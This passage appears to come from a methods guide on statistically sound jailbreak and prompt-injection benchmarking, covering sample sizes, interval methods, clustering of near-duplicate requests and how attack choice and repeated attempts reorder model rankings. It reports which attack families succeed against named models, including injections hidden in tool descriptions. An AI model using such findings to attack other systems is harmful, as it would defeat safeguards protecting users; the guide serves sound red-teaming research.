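Small tests are therefore enough to detect large differences. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this when they present the case against their own position, noting that Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high ASRs. They also cite Polo and colleagues, who estimated models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with thousands of questions, from 100 carefully selected ones. The MMLU result may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the outcome also depends on the attack.

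These numbers apply to a claim about one attack and one grader. In the previous section's invented example, the terms that shrink with more requests add up to 0.108 per request for each model, so V is 0.216. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 680 shared requests.

Ranking more than two models takes more requests, because each extra pair adds another chance of a false alarm. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models on 250 prompts each and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. It did not correct for the number of comparisons. If all seven models were equal, 21 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 21, which raises the number of shared requests needed in the worked example from 463 to about 890.

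Models with similar scores can remain statistically tied even in very large tests. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the published MMLU scores of nine models, each based on 14,042 questions. After correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, were not significant. Comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them, but Chandrahas had only the total scores.

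*SafetyFlow* (2025), which presents an automated system for building safety benchmarks, settled on about 22,500 prompts after checking how four models' results changed with the size of the test. Smaller sets gave unstable results, and larger ones added redundancy. That figure suits those prompts and models, but a tester who wants to detect a particular gap between models should calculate the number instead, since it could be far lower or higher.

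### When almost nothing succeeds

A model that resists every request in a test may still have a true ASR above zero. If its true ASR is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the ASR. With no successes in 100 requests, the bound is about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 requests with no successes.

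Two models with no successful attacks in 100 requests could therefore have true ASRs of 0.1% and 2.5%, and the test could not rank them. Small rates are hard to tell apart even when a few attacks succeed. Detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,670 requests per model if each model gets a different set. Giving both models the same requests reduces this to about 1,560 at best, if every request that succeeds against the more robust model also succeeds against the other. A tester who cannot run that many should report a tie. Stronger attacks would raise the rates and might separate the models, but the claim would then be about those attacks.

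Low rates also cause trouble for the usual margin of error, which comes from the *normal approximation*: the ASR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and compare it with several alternatives:

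- The *Wilson* interval contains every true rate that would not be surprising given the observed result. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply, so it does not collapse at zero.
- The *exact* or Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is often wider than necessary.
- The *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior assumption about the rate, here that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the results.

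The table shows what each method gives for a test of 100 requests.

| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% | 13.3% to 28.9% |

The upper limits for zero successes are slightly above 3% because these intervals allow for error in both directions, whereas the 3/n rule allows for error in only one.

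Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the approximation does much worse for robust models. If the true ASR is 1%, a test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of producing no successes, in which case the approximation gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well in the simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. For a result like 75 out of 150, the choice of interval makes almost no difference.

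The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is more resistant than another. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on none of 100 requests against model A and two of 100 against model B. If we treat the results as separate samples and use the same flat prior for each model, the probability that A has the lower true ASR is 88%. This is some evidence that A is more resistant, but readers who see 0% next to 2% may think the ranking is settled.

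### Near-duplicates and hazard clusters

The formulas so far assume requests are independent draws from the population. Two requests for the same thing in slightly different words are not independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar requests are to one another within AdvBench and within HarmBench. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to at least one other at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. HarmBench had far less repetition, with 16% of its requests counted as duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of math problems.

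*HarmBench* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about AdvBench using a different method, a mixture of manual and automated checks for shared meaning. It counted 58 distinct harmful behaviors among the 520 requests. Although the paper was introducing a rival dataset, Golchin and Wetter's results support its low count. *HarmBench* acknowledges that different wordings can be informative, but it treats rewording as part of an attack.

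Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If requests come in clusters of equal size m, and the correlation between results in the same cluster is ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of requests = n / design effect

AdvBench's 520 requests cover 58 behaviors, so they form clusters of about nine. If the correlation between results within a cluster (ρ) is 0.1, the effective number of requests is about 290. It falls to about 104 if ρ is 0.5, and to 58 if every request in a cluster gives the same result.

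For a ranking, the tester should calculate ρ from the difference between two models' results on each request, because clusters that favor one model make the ranking less reliable. A cluster can favor a model whose developer has trained it carefully against that type of request.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for three tests, using real results from Anthropic models. Clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which repeats each math problem in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. Rewordings of one harmful request resemble MGSM's translations, but their ρ may be quite different, so the tester needs to estimate it from pilot data. In *FUSE*, a test of dangerous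 chemical and biological capabilities by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 200 queries as only 162 after allowing for duplicates, so its intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

Large clusters reduce the effective number of requests even when the correlation within them is weak. Suppose a test has 500 requests in ten hazard categories, such as fraud and weapons, with 50 in each. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the effective number of requests is 145. Writing more fraud requests would barely raise that number, so it would help more to add new categories.

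This applies if the claim treats hazard categories as random. If the claim covers only these ten categories, the tester can calculate the error within each category and combine the results with weights that match the claim. Near-duplicate requests within a category are a problem in both cases.

The tester multiplies the number of requests by the estimated design effect. With a design effect of 2, the 463 shared requests in the worked example become 926. The analysis also has to account for clusters, for instance by resampling whole clusters instead of single requests, as Chandrahas's software does. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard error corrected for clustering still gave overly narrow intervals in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with clusters built in did well at every size they tried.

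Combining public datasets may add fewer new requests than expected. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Beyer and colleagues note that JBB-Behaviors overlaps with AdvBench, and that the 1,920 requests in HarmfulQA are highly repetitive. Twenty of them ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful purposes. A tester who merges datasets should remove duplicates across all of them before counting the requests.

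### Requests selected for difficulty

Testers often drop requests that seem too easy. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that the StrongREJECT dataset combines several older datasets but leaves out near-duplicates, whole categories that models almost always answered, and individual requests that models had not refused. Dropping the answered requests makes sense for a jailbreak test, since a request that models answer without any disguise cannot show whether an attack works. But the resulting ASR applies only to requests that passed this filter, and may be higher or lower than the ASR for what attackers actually ask.

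Selection can also change the order of the models if the tester used one of them to filter the requests. Suppose models A and B each comply with 10% of plain requests, independently of each other, and each always responds to a given request in the same way. If the tester keeps only the requests that A refused, A's ASR on plain requests falls to 0% while B's stays at about 10%. A larger set filtered in the same way would only make this false gap look more certain. Choosing requests because they succeeded against A in an earlier test makes A look worse instead. To avoid both biases, the tester can filter with models that are not in the ranking, although a ranked model closely related to one of the filtering models may still gain an advantage.

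Beyer and colleagues report that many papers explain poorly, or not at all, how they chose their subsets. They propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, with the full set as the standard for main claims. If a tester can run only part of a set, drawing requests at random within each hazard category before any target model has responded keeps the subset representative. Publishing the list lets others test new models on the same requests and compare them pair by pair.

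## Choose how many attack strategies to include

If a test uses only one attack strategy and model A is unusually weak against it, that weakness affects every attack prompt, however many requests the tester collects. Only adding attack strategies reduces the model-by-attack component, σ²ma, in the formula for relative error.

The table applies the formula to the invented components from the earlier example, with one grader and one response per attack prompt.

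| Requests | Attack strategies | Responses per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.475 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.76 |

Spreading 100 responses over five attacks helps more than collecting 400 extra responses under one attack. Ten attacks with ten requests each do slightly worse than five attacks with twenty each, because ten requests are too few.

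The imbalance can be larger in real data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined scores from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The interaction between the model and the wrapper, the text around each test item, had 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between the model and the item. The coefficient would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited wrappers.

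### How often the order changes

The clearest count of how often a different attack reorders models comes from prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while doing a task. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same malicious text placed either in a software tool's output or in the tool's description. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%), close to the roughly half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The move from output to description raised Gemini-3-Flash's ASR from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered GPT-4.1's from 54.9% to 6.8%.

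The choice of jailbreak can also reverse the order of two models. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on the same 100 requests with the same grader. An attack in which another model refines the prompt succeeded more often against Qwen3-0.6B than against Mistral-7B in all nine settings they tried, with averages of 52% and 40%. An attack that encodes the request succeeded less often against Qwen3-0.6B on average, at 7% compared with 16% for Mistral-7B over 36 settings.

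One cause is training against particular attacks. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to resist one optimization-based attack. It also resists similar attacks fairly well but remains vulnerable to an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt. A test that used only the first kind of attack would rank R2D2 too favorably.

Other evidence suggests that rankings can be stable. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared how 33 small open models ranked under an ensemble of six attacks and under undisguised harmful requests. Across model families, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.83, which means they agreed on the order of about 91% of model pairs, ignoring ties. The models ranged from highly resistant to almost defenseless, which makes agreement easier. A general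 reluctance to help with harmful requests may also protect a model against many jailbreaks at once, whereas a model can learn to distrust tool outputs without learning to distrust tool descriptions.

### Estimating the interaction from a published table

A table of ASRs by model and attack is enough for a rough estimate of σ²ma. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks against 49 models with 100 requests, and their three strongest attacks had average ASRs of 24%, 15% and 13% across the models. Those averages show only that some attacks are stronger than others, which does not affect the order of the models. Estimating the interaction requires the ASR for each combination of model and attack, which the paper plots as a heat map.

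Nguyen and colleagues published the individual figures for their smaller study. The table gives the percentage of 50 requests that succeeded according to their Qwen3 grader.

| Attack category | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Fictional scenario | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Harmful examples | 0 | 44 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Refinement by another model | 8 | 34 | 20 |
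| Gradient-based search | 18 | 34 | 28 |
| Genetic search | 0 | 64 | 46 |
| Rewriting by the target | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| **Average** | **10.0** | **47.3** | **23.3** |

The calculation, with rates written as proportions, has four steps:

1. **Spread between models.** Square each model's distance from the overall average of 0.268, add the squares, multiply by the eight attacks and divide by 2 (one less than the number of models). The result is 0.285.
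2. **Residuals.** From each cell, subtract the model's average and the attack's average, then add the overall average. For persuasion against Vicuna this gives 1.00 − 0.473 − 0.527 + 0.268, or about 27 percentage points more than the two averages predict. The 24 squared residuals add up to 0.447. Dividing by 14, which is (3 − 1) × (8 − 1), gives 0.032.
3. **Model component.** σ²m is about (0.285 − 0.032) / 8 = 0.032.
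4. **Interaction.** The residual figure includes noise from using only 50 requests. The average of ASR × (1 − ASR) over the cells is 0.133, so this noise is at most about 0.133 / 50 = 0.003. That leaves about 0.029 for σ²ma.

The interaction is therefore nearly as large as the differences between the models. For this grader and 50 requests, the coefficient is about 0.50 with one attack, 0.80 with four and 0.89 with eight. With one attack, even an unlimited number of requests would raise the coefficient only to 0.52.

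Three models are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the eight-attack coefficient runs from about 0.46 to almost 1. These models also differ more than usual. If their universe scores had half the spread and the interaction stayed the same, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 16 attacks instead of four.

The interaction is large, but the order of the models differs from their overall order under only two of the eight attacks. The reversal is by a single request under translation and by nine under the fictional scenario. Most of the interaction comes from changes in the size of the gaps between models. For example, Vicuna's ASR is 60 points above Qwen3-8B's under rewriting but only 6 points above it under gradient-based search. A tester should therefore count reversals as well as estimate the interaction component.

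### Attack settings and budgets

The name of an attack does not fully specify how it was run. The range of 71% to 85% that Beyer and colleagues found for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from set-ups that all included a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the system prompt from one set-up lowered the ASR from 77% to 47%. In a second experiment, on Llama 2, mishandling a single whitespace character lowered the ASR from 91% to 63%.

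Suppose one paper reports 71% for its model and another reports 85% for a different model under the same attack. The 14-point gap could come entirely from differences in set-up. To compare the models, a reader needs both run with the same code and settings, or at least evidence that the differences in settings have little effect.

Shared code does not fully solve the problem, because a setting can suit one model better than another. Many optimization-based attacks are designed to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase. According to Beyer and colleagues, a model that normally phrases its answers differently can then look more robust than it is. The tester should check that each attack works as intended on every target model and publish the settings.

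Running an attack in several settings reduces the error from choosing one setting arbitrarily, but 36 settings of one attack do not count as 36 attack strategies. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* shows the effect of this mistake on 36 wrappers made by combining two sets of six parts. Treating the wrappers as 36 independent draws gave a coefficient of 0.629, while an analysis that accounted for how they were combined gave 0.257.

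Each attack also needs a *budget*, such as a maximum number of attack prompts and responses per request. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Ranking models requires giving each attack the same budget against every model. Budgets can differ between attacks, and in the study by Nguyen and colleagues they ranged from one to 25 responses per request. But an attack with more tries usually succeeds more often, so it has more influence on the models' average scores. Attacks with the same number of responses can still use different amounts of computation, because some run helper models or long calculations before sending anything.

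### Fixed or adapted attack prompts

A tester can write the attack prompts once and send them to every model, or adapt the attack to each model. Fixed prompts keep the design crossed, but developers may have trained their models on published prompts, and a fixed set doesn't account for real attackers, who can change a prompt that fails.

Adapted prompts are nested within models, so luck in the search adds to the relative error. If the attack searches for a new prompt for each request, most of that luck averages out over the requests. If it reuses one template per model for every request, a poor template lowers the ASR on all of them, and only more runs of the search reduce the error. With r independent runs per attack, the tester adds the variance between runs, divided by na × r, to the relative error.

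Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *JailBound*, a study of 46 models. They optimized attacks separately on each open model to compare model families. To test whether attacks carry over, they optimized them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then tried them on the other models. The second approach takes less compute and works on closed models, but models that resemble the one used for optimization may look weaker than they would under other attacks.

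Shen and colleagues used the same Llama-3.1-8B model to generate the prompts for every adaptive attack. This way, the attacker's quality doesn't depend on the target model, as it would if each target rewrote its own prompts. But the scores apply only to attacks that use Llama-3.1-8B, and attacks that use a stronger model might rank the targets in a different order.

### Average or worst case

An average over attacks suits a claim about a typical attack, or about a known mix of attacks if the tester weights them to match. A determined attacker can keep trying until something works, so a claim about that attacker needs a worst-case score. Common worst-case scores are the highest ASR of any single attack and the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds.

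The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how results from different attack settings are combined. For the 36 settings of the encoding attack against Mistral-7B, Maple and colleagues report an average ASR of 16% and a highest ASR of 81%, while all 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 3%, the highest was 17%, and 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

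Adding attacks makes the average ASR across attacks more precise without biasing it, but the maximum ASR can only rise or stay the same. A model tested against more attacks will therefore tend to look worse when models are compared by their maximums. Random error also pushes the maximum upward. If ten attacks each have a true ASR of 10% and each is measured on 100 requests, with independent errors, the highest observed ASR will typically be about 15%.

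Grading errors accumulate in the same way when one success is enough. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a model that never complies has a 22% chance of at least one false success in 25 tries. A false success would be almost certain with the six-attack ensemble, which uses 727 prompts per request. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two graders to agree that a response was harmful.

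Variance analysis works for a worst-case score if the list of attacks is fixed. For each request, the tester records whether any listed attack succeeded, and can then calculate the error from the choice of requests as before. The analysis cannot predict how much an attack outside the list would raise the score, because the increase could depend on a single exceptional attack. Dividing σ²ma by the number of attacks is therefore valid only for an average score, not a worst-case one.

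The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the worst case differently. It counts "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, and estimates the cost of finding one. For models with no universal jailbreak, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the estimated cost is only a lower bound, and the count alone cannot rank them because it is zero for each.

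Averages can also be distorted when some models face fewer kinds of attack than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of attack but Fable 5.1 with only two. On the two shared families, Fable 5 had an ASR of 2.72%, Opus 4.8 had 5.76% and Fable 5.1 had 8.19%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also each faced about 50,000 attempts from an obfuscation attack that almost always failed. Including those attempts in an overall ASR would have made these two models look even better relative to Fable 5.1.

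### Whether attacks are a sample

The attacks in a test are not a random sample of all possible jailbreaks, and attackers design new ones to defeat current defenses. A coefficient calculated from old attacks may therefore be a poor guide to next year's attacks.

People who treat hand-picked conditions as random usually argue that doing so still answers a useful question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model) as random to find out whether a model's rank would hold if either changed. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide partly because the analysis included only five models, and it doesn't account for any bias in the choice of conditions.

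The tester can avoid much of the objection by listing the attack categories, such as role-play, translation and persuasion, and treating them as fixed. The strategies tested in each category then represent similar strategies, and the claim covers only the listed categories. With c categories and k strategies in each, the tester divides the model-by-strategy variance within categories by c × k. To estimate that variance, the tester needs at least two strategies in some categories, and preferably in all.

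The tester must also decide how to pick strategies within a category. Drawing them at random from a catalog of published attacks supports a claim about the average published attack. Taking the strongest known attacks gives a harder test, but which ones are strongest depends on the models they were tested on. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) covered all eight categories of a taxonomy and chose the attack settings that succeeded most often on three development models. Models used to choose the attacks should be left out of the ranking, as should models used to select requests for difficulty.

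## Choose how many responses to sample per attack prompt

A model's responses to the same attack prompt can vary from one try to the next. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the estimated attack success rate (ASR) more precise, though usually less so than collecting the same number of responses to new prompts. It also lets a tester measure how often an attacker succeeds within several tries, and models can rank differently on that measure than on single attempts.

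### Variation between and within prompts

Each attack prompt has its own probability of success against a given model. Let B be the variance of these probabilities from one prompt to the next. Let W be the variance of the yes-or-no grades that a single prompt produces, averaged over all the prompts. With N independent prompts and R responses to each, the variance of the model's ASR is:

[B + W/R] / N

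Miller derives this result for language model tests in general. New prompts reduce both parts of the variance, while extra responses reduce only W. The table uses invented values of 0.10 for B and 0.06 for W, which fit an ASR of 20%.

| Attack prompts | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | – | 2.2 points |
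| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Sampling five responses per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error by less than half a point. Using the same 1,000 responses to test new prompts cuts the standard error by more than half.

Responses to the same prompt form a cluster, much like near-duplicate requests. A tester who treats 1,000 responses to 200 prompts as independent will report a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 2.4. To avoid this, the tester can average the grades for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

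Repeats pay when new prompts are expensive. In optimization-based attacks, for example, most of the cost lies in finding the prompt, and another response to it adds very little. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per prompt is:

R = √[(W/B) × (cost of making a prompt / cost of one response)]

In the example, R is 3 if making a prompt costs as much as 15 responses. If new prompts cost nothing to make, it is best to sample one response per prompt.

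Repeats also help when the claim is only about the prompts tested, because B then drops out of the error. In that case, one response to each of the 200 prompts gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and five responses to each give 0.8.

### Repeats in a comparison of two models

Sampling more responses per prompt improves a ranking more than it improves a single model's score, because giving both models the same prompts cancels much of the variation between prompts but not the random variation in each model's responses.

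Suppose both models have the B and W above, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.7 across prompts. The between-prompt variance of the gap is then 0.06, and the within-prompt variance is 0.12. With 200 prompts, sampling five responses per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to 2.0. Sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts would lower it further, to 1.3 points.

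*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern across many pairs of models on tests of ability, such as math and coding. Within-question variation usually contributed more to the variation in the gap than between-question variation did. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 8 points for the gap to be statistically significant with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

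Jailbreak tests may not behave in the same way. A model that firmly refuses most prompts gives nearly the same result every time, so averaging several responses per prompt removes little noise. A tester needs at least two responses to some prompts to measure how much the results vary.

### Temperature and seeds

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one. A *seed* is the number that starts the random draw, so responses with different seeds are different samples. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result still comes from one draw.

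Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W, unless the claim is about the model at temperature zero. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right varies by question, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question was already 1/4, so the tester gains no precision and can no longer improve the result by sampling more answers per question.

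Changing the temperature can also move the average score, and by different amounts for different models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave 440 undisguised harmful requests to versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. The Llama versions complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral versions. The tester should therefore specify temperature in the threat model and choose settings that attackers can use.

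Fraser and colleagues also ran the same test five times on the same model at temperature 0.7. The scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion, and they varied more for the retrained models than for the originals. The widest range, 73% to 82%, came from five models that they had retrained with different seeds. With 440 fixed requests, random variation in the responses produces a standard error of at most 2 points at these rates, so five runs of one model would typically span less than 5 points. Retraining probably accounts for some of the 9-point range. Claims about a training method need to account for this variation between retrained models, but claims about one released model don't.

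*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often the verdict on a single request changes. Larsen sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. A grader classified the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received different verdicts across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% did.

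Temperature zero did not make the models fully repeatable, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Commercial models vary too. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5's responses were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

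Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero and three or more at higher temperatures, based on how often a small sample gives the same verdict as the majority of a larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, one response agreed with the majority of five for 90.3% of requests, and three responses agreed for 94.8%. This agreement matters when labeling each request as safe or unsafe, but ranking models requires only the average. A single response per prompt estimates that average without bias, because chance refusals and compliances balance out over many prompts.

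### When more attempts reverse the order

Suppose model X complies with each attack prompt 10% of the time, while model Y always complies with 20% of the prompts and never with the rest. The table shows the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

X looks safer on one attempt but much worse over ten. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on the threat model. The single-attempt figure may matter more if the developer bans users after one suspicious prompt. The later rows are more realistic if an attacker can automate thousands of attempts.

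The same split between B and W explains the reversal. All of X's variance lies within prompts, so a new attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed, while all of Y's lies between prompts, so repeating a prompt always gives the same result. If P is the ASR on one attempt, the ASR over two attempts is exactly 1 − (1 − P)² − B. If two models have the same single-attempt ASR, the one with more variance between prompts therefore has the lower ASR over two attempts.

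*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. Feng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini with an attack that makes random changes to the text of each request. With a grader built for the HarmBench dataset, their fitted curves give a single-attempt ASR of about 5% for Llama and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini. The curves cross at roughly 50 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts Llama had the higher ASR, at 97.6% against 92.6%. With a second grader, GPT-4.1-mini's ASR was still slightly higher after 1,000 attempts, at 88.6% against 88.0%.

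A few attempts may not show how such curves continue. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew one to five responses per JailbreakBench prompt from four small models and counted an attack as successful if any response was harmful. The ASR rose with each added response, and the models that complied more often when sampled once per prompt also complied more often when sampled five times. Most of the increase came by about the third response, so they recommend drawing about three.

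The data don't fully support that recommendation. With three responses per prompt, one model had 16 successes and another had four, and simple rules, not a trained grader or a person, determined what counted as a success. We would also expect to see the flattening in any model. Model X eventually complies with every prompt, yet it gains 17 points between one attempt and three and only 14 between three and five. Three responses may be enough for a routine check, but they cannot show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

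A tester who has drawn n responses to a prompt can estimate the chance of success within any smaller number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a study of repeated sampling, estimates this without bias by calculating the share of all possible groups of k responses, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the observed success rate, is biased. With two successes in ten responses, the unbiased method gives a 78% chance of success within five attempts, while the formula gives 67%.

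### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running 1,000 attempts on every prompt is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the result from far fewer. It works in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes.
2. **Fit.** The method assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It finds the values that make the observed counts most likely.
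3. **Extrapolate.** The share of requests still unbroken after a larger number of attempts, N, is approximately the share unbroken after n attempts multiplied by (n/N)^α.

If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, SABER predicts that 30% × √(100/1,000), or about 9.5%, will remain after 1,000. The ASR would rise from 70% to 90.5%. A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the ASR climbs slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

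Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two target models, two graders and 159 requests from HarmBench. They made 10,000 real attempts on each request to establish the true figures. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the ASR over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The biased method described above was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

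An average error of 1.66 points is good enough for estimating risk, but it can still put models in the wrong order. For the random-text attack and the second grader, SABER predicted 88.9% for Llama and 82.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The true figures were almost tied, at 88.0% and 88.6%.

SABER also depends on the Beta assumption, which passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. The basic version implies that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for requests that a model never answers, in which the ASR levels off below 100%. But a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so it may be impossible to tell from the data which version is right.

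Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this limit is general. If a tester makes n attempts per prompt, the results determine the success rate for up to n attempts. Beyond n, they usually leave a range of possible rates, however many prompts the test includes. In the example with 30% unbroken after 100 attempts, the share unbroken after 1,000 could be, from that figure alone, anywhere from almost zero (if every prompt had the same success rate) to 30% (if the unbroken prompts could never succeed). The success counts for individual prompts narrow the range, and the Beta assumption reduces it to a single value, 9.5%.

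The range varies widely in practice. Singh and Singh reanalyzed four sets of published results on math and coding problems with 10,000 attempts per problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. With 64 attempts, the range on the two sets of competition math problems shrank to about 3% of its value. This is encouraging for SABER's 100 attempts, although the analysis assumes an unlimited supply of problems. The Beta assumption can still fail badly. On a set of school math problems, it understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85, though that share was only about 0.2%.

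A tester can therefore use SABER to decide whether many attempts are likely to change a ranking, but should run the full number before publishing a ranking that depends on the result. Adding requests often improves the forecast more than making many attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

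### Requiring several harmful verdicts

Language-model graders can also give different verdicts on the same response. In their main experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues tested the effect of counting a jailbreak only when the grader calls it harmful every time. They ran four attacks against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the Llama Guard grader and five seeds.

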